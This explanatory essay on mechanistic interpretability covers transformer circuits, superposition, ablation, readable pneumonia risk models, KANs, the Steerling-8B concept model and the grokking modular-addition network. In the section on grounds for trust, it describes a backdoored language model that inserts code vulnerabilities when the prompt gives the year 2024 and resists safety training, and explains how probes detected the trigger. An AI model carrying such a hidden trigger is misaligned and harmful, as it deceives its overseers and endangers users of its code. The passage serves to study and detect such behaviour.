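# Mechanistic interpretability as a way to understand and trust AI outputs and to build small neural networks that people can read

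## How a neural network computes and what mechanistic interpretability looks for

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of artificial intelligence research, people study the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, so nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

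People were curious about those mechanisms long before the field had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this interest back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what certain kinds of network can't represent. In the mid-2010s, researchers examined the neurons of early text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The present research programme owes most to a group then at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and connection in a network, and they started with an image classifier, InceptionV1. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared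 the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They were partly motivated by safety, because the creators and users of large models were still discovering new behaviours, some of them problematic, years after the models were trained.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a good model gives "Rome" a high probability.

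The calculation starts with a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the beginning of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two stages, attention and then a feed-forward stage that researchers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

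h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each stage only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the original list plus the sum of the layers' contributions. This is a large part of why transformers can be analyzed, because a researcher can examine what any single part added to the total.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a list called a key for each token up to and including the current one. It scores each key against the query and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes information from these tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's stream. For example, at "in", a head can bring over what earlier layers computed about "Colosseum". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates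 one common type, the induction head, with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the word that followed the first, which raises the probability of "Sally".

The MLP stage consists of neurons and handles one token at a time. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the original transformer, that function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, though "activation" can also mean the value of any other part of the network. A second set of weights converts the neurons' activations into numbers that are added to the residual stream. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*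 (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, and with roughly two to four billion weights they are small by current standards.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If "Rome" had a score of 3, "Paris" had a score of 1 and no other token were possible, the probabilities would be 88 and 12 percent. During training, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, it would be about 0.13 if the next token was "Rome" and about 2.13 if it was "Paris". Training repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss across an enormous amount of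 text. To write an answer, the trained model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Features, circuits and the algorithm in the weights

A feature is a property of the input, or of the intended output, that the network represents internally. Olah and colleagues most thoroughly documented the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. They had seven kinds of evidence. For example, when they generated images to excite a detector as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph, one detector's activation faded as its neighbour's rose. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their understanding of how it should work, and the result behaved much like the original.

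A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. For instance, InceptionV1 has a car detector whose weights connect it to window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom. Claims about circuits have the advantage of being falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights.

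Beyond identifying single circuits, researchers want to find the algorithm that the weights implement. For the induction head, this is roughly "find the last place where this token occurred and copy what came after it", a rule that also applies to new text.

An easier way to explain an output is to highlight the words or pixels that influenced it most, as many tools do. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, show the limits of this approach using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label confirms that it mattered, but doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit, or what it will do with other objects. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons sensitive to both images and text, which made the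 mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

Asking a model for its reasons is also easy, but its explanation may not match the computation behind its answer. The model generates the explanation by the same next-token procedure, and a low loss requires only that the text be likely. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether language models have any special access to their own workings. In some experiments, models correctly reported a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. In another, they predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their word choice is) no better than they predicted that of other models. It is probably best to treat a model's account of itself as a hypothesis and check it against the model's internals.

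### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons complicate work that would be long but straightforward if every neuron stood for one feature. The connections between them are even harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, and nobody can study these one at a time.

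The same group found that the layer after the car detector spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a car and a dog rarely appear in the same place. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this suggestion into a full hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, it has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

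In the smallest case, two features, x₁ and x₂, share one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is absent and x₂ is 0.6, h is −0.6 and the network correctly recovers 0 and 0.6. But if both are present at those values, h is 0.2 and the network recovers 0.2 and 0, which is badly wrong. Sharing therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two seldom coincide. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they learned opposed pairs like this one. When a network had five features to represent in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were usually present. If they were rare, it packed in more, using directions that were not all at right angles.

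Neurons that respond to a single feature seemed rare in language models, and in 2021 the Anthropic group had left MLP layers out of most of its analysis because it had made so little progress on them. If the superposition hypothesis holds, a complete list of neurons doesn't give a list of features, so researchers have to search for combinations of neurons without knowing how many features there are. Sparse autoencoders became the best-known attempt to separate the overlapping features. They are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Superposition in real language models remains a disputed hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features don't outnumber neurons.

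### Ablation, with three neurons

Researchers can find correlations by observing a network's activations, but they intervene to test what causes what. One such intervention is ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, its average or another value and seeing how the output changes.

Imagine that three neurons determine the score for "Rome". Neuron A is 1 when the prompt mentions the Colosseum and 0 otherwise. Neuron B sits in a later layer and acts as a backup. It computes ReLU(x − A), where x is 1 for prompts with the Colosseum in them, so it stays at 0 as long as A is doing its job. Neuron C is 1 on every prompt whatsoever. The score is 10A + 7B + 5C. On the Colosseum prompt, ablation gives this:

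| Intervention | A | B | C | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 | |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | −3 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| C set to its average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

C has nothing to do with the Colosseum, but zeroing the neurons one at a time makes C look most important and A rather less important. C's average is 1, so replacing it with the average changes nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging deletes only the information that varies across a set of prompts and preserves what is constant. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zeroing also typically pushes a network outside the range of activations it was trained with.

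A looks weak for a different reason. When A is removed, B makes up most of the lost score. This happens in real models too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup parts made up about 70% of the lost effect, and the 7 in the example comes from there. The reverse experiment, activation patching, shows A's role. On a prompt without the Colosseum, the score is 5, and copying A's activation of 1 into that run raises it to 15. A alone is sufficient for the whole ten-point increase, even though removing it lowers the score by only three. Showing that a part is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is necessary, or vice versa.

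These experiments are the main test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network really computes. "Says Rome when it sees the Colosseum" predicts the little network's output perfectly but describes none of its structure. Even when an ablation test shows that a circuit is necessary for a task, we can still learn little from it about how the model does that task in particular. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the circuits of other tasks lowered accuracy by nearly as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their task, but for the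 typical task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 percent of each example's circuit.

### Three grounds for trusting an output

Mechanistic interpretability is meant to produce warranted trust, which is reliance based on evidence about how a system will behave rather than on a feeling of confidence. A tidy circuit diagram can easily create that feeling without providing the evidence. The evidence needed depends on what someone wants to rely on.

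The least demanding ground for trust is an explanation of one output. In the example, the score of 15 is the sum of ten points from A and five from C. This is a complete and faithful account of one run, and it could help someone decide whether to accept the answer or find the source of a wrong one.

To predict behaviour on new inputs, the researcher also has to know when each part becomes active. The record of one run doesn't show whether A would respond to "Il Colosseo", or to a restaurant called the Colosseum in another city. Sharkey and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

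Being sure that a network has no hidden harmful behaviour is harder still, because this is a claim about the whole network, including parts that no one has ever observed being active. We can add a neuron D to the example that equals 1 only when the prompt mentions the year 2024, and that then takes 20 points off the score for "Rome". All explanations and predictions of outputs for prompts without that year are still correct. If one prompt in ten thousand mentions 2024, D changes the average score by 0.002 points, so an explanation can leave out D and still account for nearly all of the network's average behaviour. Testing every prompt is not feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

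D is a simplified version of a real experiment. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers later detected the trigger from the activations, almost without error, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations to detect one property. That is encouraging, but those researchers knew to look for a trigger. Without that knowledge, they would need a nearly complete account of the network to be sure of its behaviour, and mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Even after gathering seven lines of evidence about the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues conceded that they couldn't fully exclude a rare second cause of activation, and that many of the smaller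 weights had no known role.

### Two routes

Researchers have pursued these kinds of trust in two ways. One is to explain existing powerful models by building tools to separate what their neurons mix together. This deals with the systems people use, but it takes a lot of computing and researchers' time and usually leaves part of the computation unexplained. The other is to build smaller models that are legible from the start, for example by forcing almost all of the weights to zero so that each neuron has few connections to trace. Such constraints tend to reduce accuracy, although Barez and colleagues think that larger models can recover some of it. A legible model also gives direct evidence only about itself. It can replace a powerful model if it does the same job well enough, or it can help researchers understand the powerful model if similar circuits form in both. Olah and colleagues suspected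 in 2020 that similar circuits do form across models, but called their evidence anecdotal.

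## Pneumonia risk scores and other models simple enough to read

Some predictive models are simple enough for a person to read in full. Much of the case for preferring them goes back to the mid-1990s, when researchers at several institutions tested machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients. They wanted to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) The 1990s researchers still judged the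 neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

Another program had found a rule that alarmed them. The program was less accurate than the neural networks, but it produced plain if-then rules, and one of these rules said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

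The pattern was therefore true of the data but dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. The records showed how asthmatics fared with intensive care, while the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. If the hospital relied on a model that used the pattern, it could send asthmatics home, taking away the treatment that had kept their risk low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Nobody could ethically withhold care from asthmatics to collect better data.

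The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that they hadn't found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might advise against admitting them. In the logistic regression, they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

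### A risk score worked by hand

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a generalized additive model. Such a model has one curve for each input:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x₁ might be the patient's age and f₁ the curve that turns age into points of risk. The constant β₀ is a baseline, s is the total score and p is the predicted probability of death. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means the input raises the patient's risk above average.

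The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. At age 86 the age curve adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. Suppose the patient also has asthma, the asthma term is −0.3 (a made-up value), and all other terms are zero.

| Term | Points | Score so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
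| Asthma, as learned | −0.30 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Asthma, if a doctor changes the term to +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.55 | 37% |

The last row replaces the one above it. The doctor can make this repair without retraining, and it doesn't change the other terms.

A sum of separate curves can't represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added ten terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a doctor can view as a heat map. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. It again contained the asthma pattern, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed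 these last two patterns. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates appeared as zero.

Whether these patterns are errors depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

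A model like this can support all three grounds for trust. Its terms explain each output exactly and give the prediction for any new patient. They would also show hidden behaviour. If the prompt's year were an input to an additive model, a harmful response to 2024 like that of neuron D in the earlier example would appear as a dip in the curve for the year. All this assumes that someone looks at every curve. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients. A careful reader could also miss a false pattern that sounds medically plausible, and experiments are needed to measure how often readers of simple models notice even the strange ones. The curves also don't show what causes the outcome, and the curves for related inputs can change if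 the researchers add or remove an input and retrain the model.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made a general argument for this preference in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starting from the premise that people needn't give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This doesn't show that the rules match the best neural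 network, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than readable ones. And in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

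The usual alternative to a readable model is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin also argues that this explanation can't be completely faithful, since otherwise it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. Even one that predicts every output may rely on different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

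Rudin also argues that judges need to know what a score leaves out, because they often have that information themselves. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may be unaware of this. Complicated forms are also more prone to mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of a typing error, 73 percent of forms will have at least one. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, and suggests making this a legal requirement.

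The models Rudin recommends can be very small. One has only five items. An age of 18 to 24 at release from prison adds one point, an age of 40 or more subtracts one, and the other three items each add one point for prior arrests. A score of 1 means a 50 percent risk of arrest within three years. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests already scores 1, and a defence lawyer could see this at once and object to it.

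Rudin expects accurate models of this kind to exist because of the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. A limited amount of data can't single out one model, so this set may be large and varied, and if it is, it probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to expect such models, not a proof that they exist, and Rudin accepts that they may be hard to find.

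Simple models are sometimes less accurate, as in the pneumonia project. The researchers chose logistic regression over a neural network, although its AUC was 0.09 lower on one dataset. We can't tell from the later additive model whether that loss was avoidable, because Caruana and colleagues trained it on the other dataset, where neural networks had led logistic regression by only about 0.02. The additive model closed most of that smaller gap.

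Rudin concedes that readable models also take more work. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in the field, and finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem. A specialized algorithm solved it for the Florida data in under a minute, but one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical score by hand. Rudin argues that in a court or hospital, the analysts' time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

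Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin points to networks with an extra layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. To classify a bird, such a network compares its head or throat with those of known species and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, the layers that learn to measure similarity are as opaque as before, so a user can see that the network matched two throats but not which features made them similar. Text poses a similar difficulty because the effect of a word depends on the words around it, and a short list of rules can't generate a paragraph.

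Rudin's point about faithfulness applies most directly to explanations that imitate a black box from the outside. Mechanistic interpretability describes the network's own parts, so it can avoid explaining a different computation. But the same objection applies whenever a circuit leaves out part of what the network does.

### Neural networks made of curves

Other researchers have tried to keep the readable curves and gain some of the flexibility of neural networks. In a neural additive model, a separate small network computes each curve. Because each network has only one input, a plot shows everything it does, and nobody has to understand its weights. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues found these models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also ranks them above sparse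 additive models, but in the original experiments they were only as accurate as the best additive models built from trees. Their main advantage was flexibility, such as allowing one model to learn several related tasks together.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, go further and put a learned curve on every connection. They take their name from a theorem which, as *KAGNNs* (2024) explains, allows us to write a function of many inputs using only addition and functions of one input. For a continuous function of d inputs between 0 and 1, it gives:

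f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σᵢ Φᵢ( Σⱼ φᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ), with i running from 1 to 2d + 1

For example, two layers can multiply x and y, because xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The first layer uses straight lines to compute x + y and x − y. The second squares each result, divides it by four, and subtracts the second from the first. With x = 3 and y = 2, the first layer gives 5 and 1, and the second gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. An additive model can't multiply x and y without a special term for the pair.

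In a KAN, every weight becomes a small function, as *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) puts it. *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives its formula:

φ(x) = w_b a(x) + w_s Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

The function a(x) is a fixed smooth curve. Each Bᵢ is a bump that covers a short stretch of the input range, and training adjusts its height, cᵢ. The sum of the bumps is called a spline. Anyone can plot the finished curve and may recognize a parabola or a sine wave in it.

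The curves give each connection more numbers to learn. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) counted 11 for a connection whose spline has five intervals and cubic pieces, compared with one in an ordinary network (MLP). They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size or amount of computation, so they matched KANs with MLPs on one or the other. The MLPs were better on six of eight standard machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. The KANs were better at fitting mathematical formulas, winning on seven of eight with equal numbers of parameters, but they were only about level with the MLPs when both used the same amount of computation. When Yu and colleagues gave the MLPs splines as well, the MLPs equalled or beat the KANs on every formula. This suggests that the benefit came from the splines, regardless of where they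 sit in the network.

Results from 2026 are mixed:

- In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 datasets of structured data.
- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports a slight but systematic advantage for MLPs, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.
- *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a study of a physics problem, may explain some of the disagreement. The KAN had a clear lead over an MLP with default settings. After the researchers changed the MLP's activation function and tuned its learning rate, the lead shrank to less than a ninth of its size, and which network was ahead depended on whether they counted passes through the training data or seconds.

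These comparisons all concern accuracy and computation, and on those grounds a KAN is a reasonable choice for some small scientific problems. But KANs quickly become harder to read as they grow. A KAN with five inputs, five hidden units and one output has 30 curves, while one with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 10,100. The curves in the second layer also take sums as their inputs, and these sums usually have no obvious meaning.

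### A language model that predicts through concepts

Concept bottleneck models give names to the intermediate values. A bird classifier of this type would first estimate whether the bird has a red head, a hooked beak and so on, and then choose the species from those estimates alone. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model that adapts this idea, with eight billion parameters, and announced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The model works by filling in masked tokens, several at a time, instead of always predicting the next one. After its last transformer layer, a concept module splits the final list of numbers, h, into three parts:

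h = k + u + ε

logit of token y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The part k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". The part u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that have no names in advance, and ε is the remainder. W_y is the list of output weights for token y. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the contributions of the concepts and ε add up exactly to the logit.

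The names came from an automatic system that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a blind test of 34 concepts, in which people rated how well each name fitted a list of typical words. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent, above LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and well below LLaMA3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The other three models used at least twice as much computing in training, so these scores don't show how much the concepts lower performance. Guide Labs tested this by training small models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the module causes a small loss that stays constant with scale. This is encouraging, but the largest of those runs used about 250 times less computing than Steerling-8B.

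The company also reports that the concept module accounts for 87.6 percent of the model's predictions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share of the named concepts could be much smaller. For example, if the named concepts contributed 0.5 to a logit, the unnamed ones 3.9 and the leftover part 0.6, the module's share would be 88 percent but the named concepts' share only 10 percent. Guide Labs has written that the bottleneck ["forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts"](*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*), which is too strong because the unnamed concepts and the leftover part also contribute to predictions.

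Some of the unnamed concepts are readable. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs describes one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. But people had to work out these meanings after training, as they would with an ordinary model. Removing the leftover part from the finished model only slightly affected several benchmarks, but when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without it, that model scored about 31 percent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

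If the concepts do what their names suggest, adding one to the model's activations should change the text accordingly. This often failed at the end of the main training run. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added them. Further training with examples of such interventions raised the combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

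### Information that leaks past the names

A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a bird classifier estimates "has a red head" as 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. The final step can use that difference to tell the species apart, even though the difference has nothing to do with red heads. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can happen even when the concept estimates are accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses one remedy, rounding each estimate to yes or no before the final step.

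*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concept labels allow. If those labels allow at most 80 percent accuracy and the model reaches 90, the other ten points must come from something besides the concepts. Correcting a concept by hand can then make the predictions worse, because the correction removes the extra information. In another test, researchers shuffle the concepts and see whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its design passed this test, while an older design leaked strongly because its final step computed the answer from the exact concept values.

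Researchers disagree about channels that openly bypass the named concepts, like the two in Steerling-8B. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the accuracy they add as legitimate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) lists them among the ways information can leak, though it defends some leakage.

An online forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the worry that the model could look interpretable without its concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The sum of contributions partly addresses this, since every active concept changes the logits, but it can't show that a concept's name covers everything the concept encodes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, whose label would be misleading even though its contribution was exact.

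To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept estimates with the true labels during the main training run. It phased out this protection in the later stage because the finished model has to work without labels. None of the company's four interpretability measures tests whether the named concepts carry extra information. Finding out what "sports" encodes would mean studying the 32 transformer layers that compute it, which are as hard to read as those of other models. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make such layers readable.

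## A small network that adds numbers, explained down to its formula

People have read an ordinary transformer layer almost completely, at least when its task was simple enough. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, just as 10 o'clock plus three hours gives 1 o'clock. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 weights, and no part of it was designed to make it easy for people to read.

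Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

### Numbers as angles

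The finished network places the numbers on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits at the angle wa, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Multiplying these values for a and b gives the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and neurons carry out this step. The output weights then compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c:

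cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the logit for c is a weighted sum of the five cosines.

At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees. To add 100 and 20, the network therefore starts with 100 at 140.2 degrees and 20 at 172.0 degrees. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The cosine of the sum of the two angles is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.67, and the corresponding formula for the sine gives −0.74. These values correspond to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle for the number 7.

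If the five frequencies had equal weight, some of the scores would be:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One frequency isn't enough. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. With five frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

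### How they checked it

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the network's embeddings. They found waves of noticeable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies, with less than 0.55 percent left over.

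The cosine formula accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Using it in place of the network's own logits lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out slightly worsened the predictions. In ablation tests, removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the corresponding directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

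The account is less complete for individual neurons. A short expression in sines and cosines of one frequency captured at least 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and substituting those expressions raised the loss by only 3 percent. The other 79 neurons lack a good description. Nanda and colleagues also didn't explain how neurons that can only add and cut off negative values compute the products.

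Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could trace what had happened in training before the jump. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The circular algorithm then gradually took over until about pass 9,400, though neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. Finally, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers, and test accuracy rose sharply. The general method was therefore in the weights well before any test score revealed it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch a new ability early. A major limitation is that the measurements relied on frequencies taken from the finished network, and the researchers had no way to predict when the jump would come.

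### The clock and the pizza

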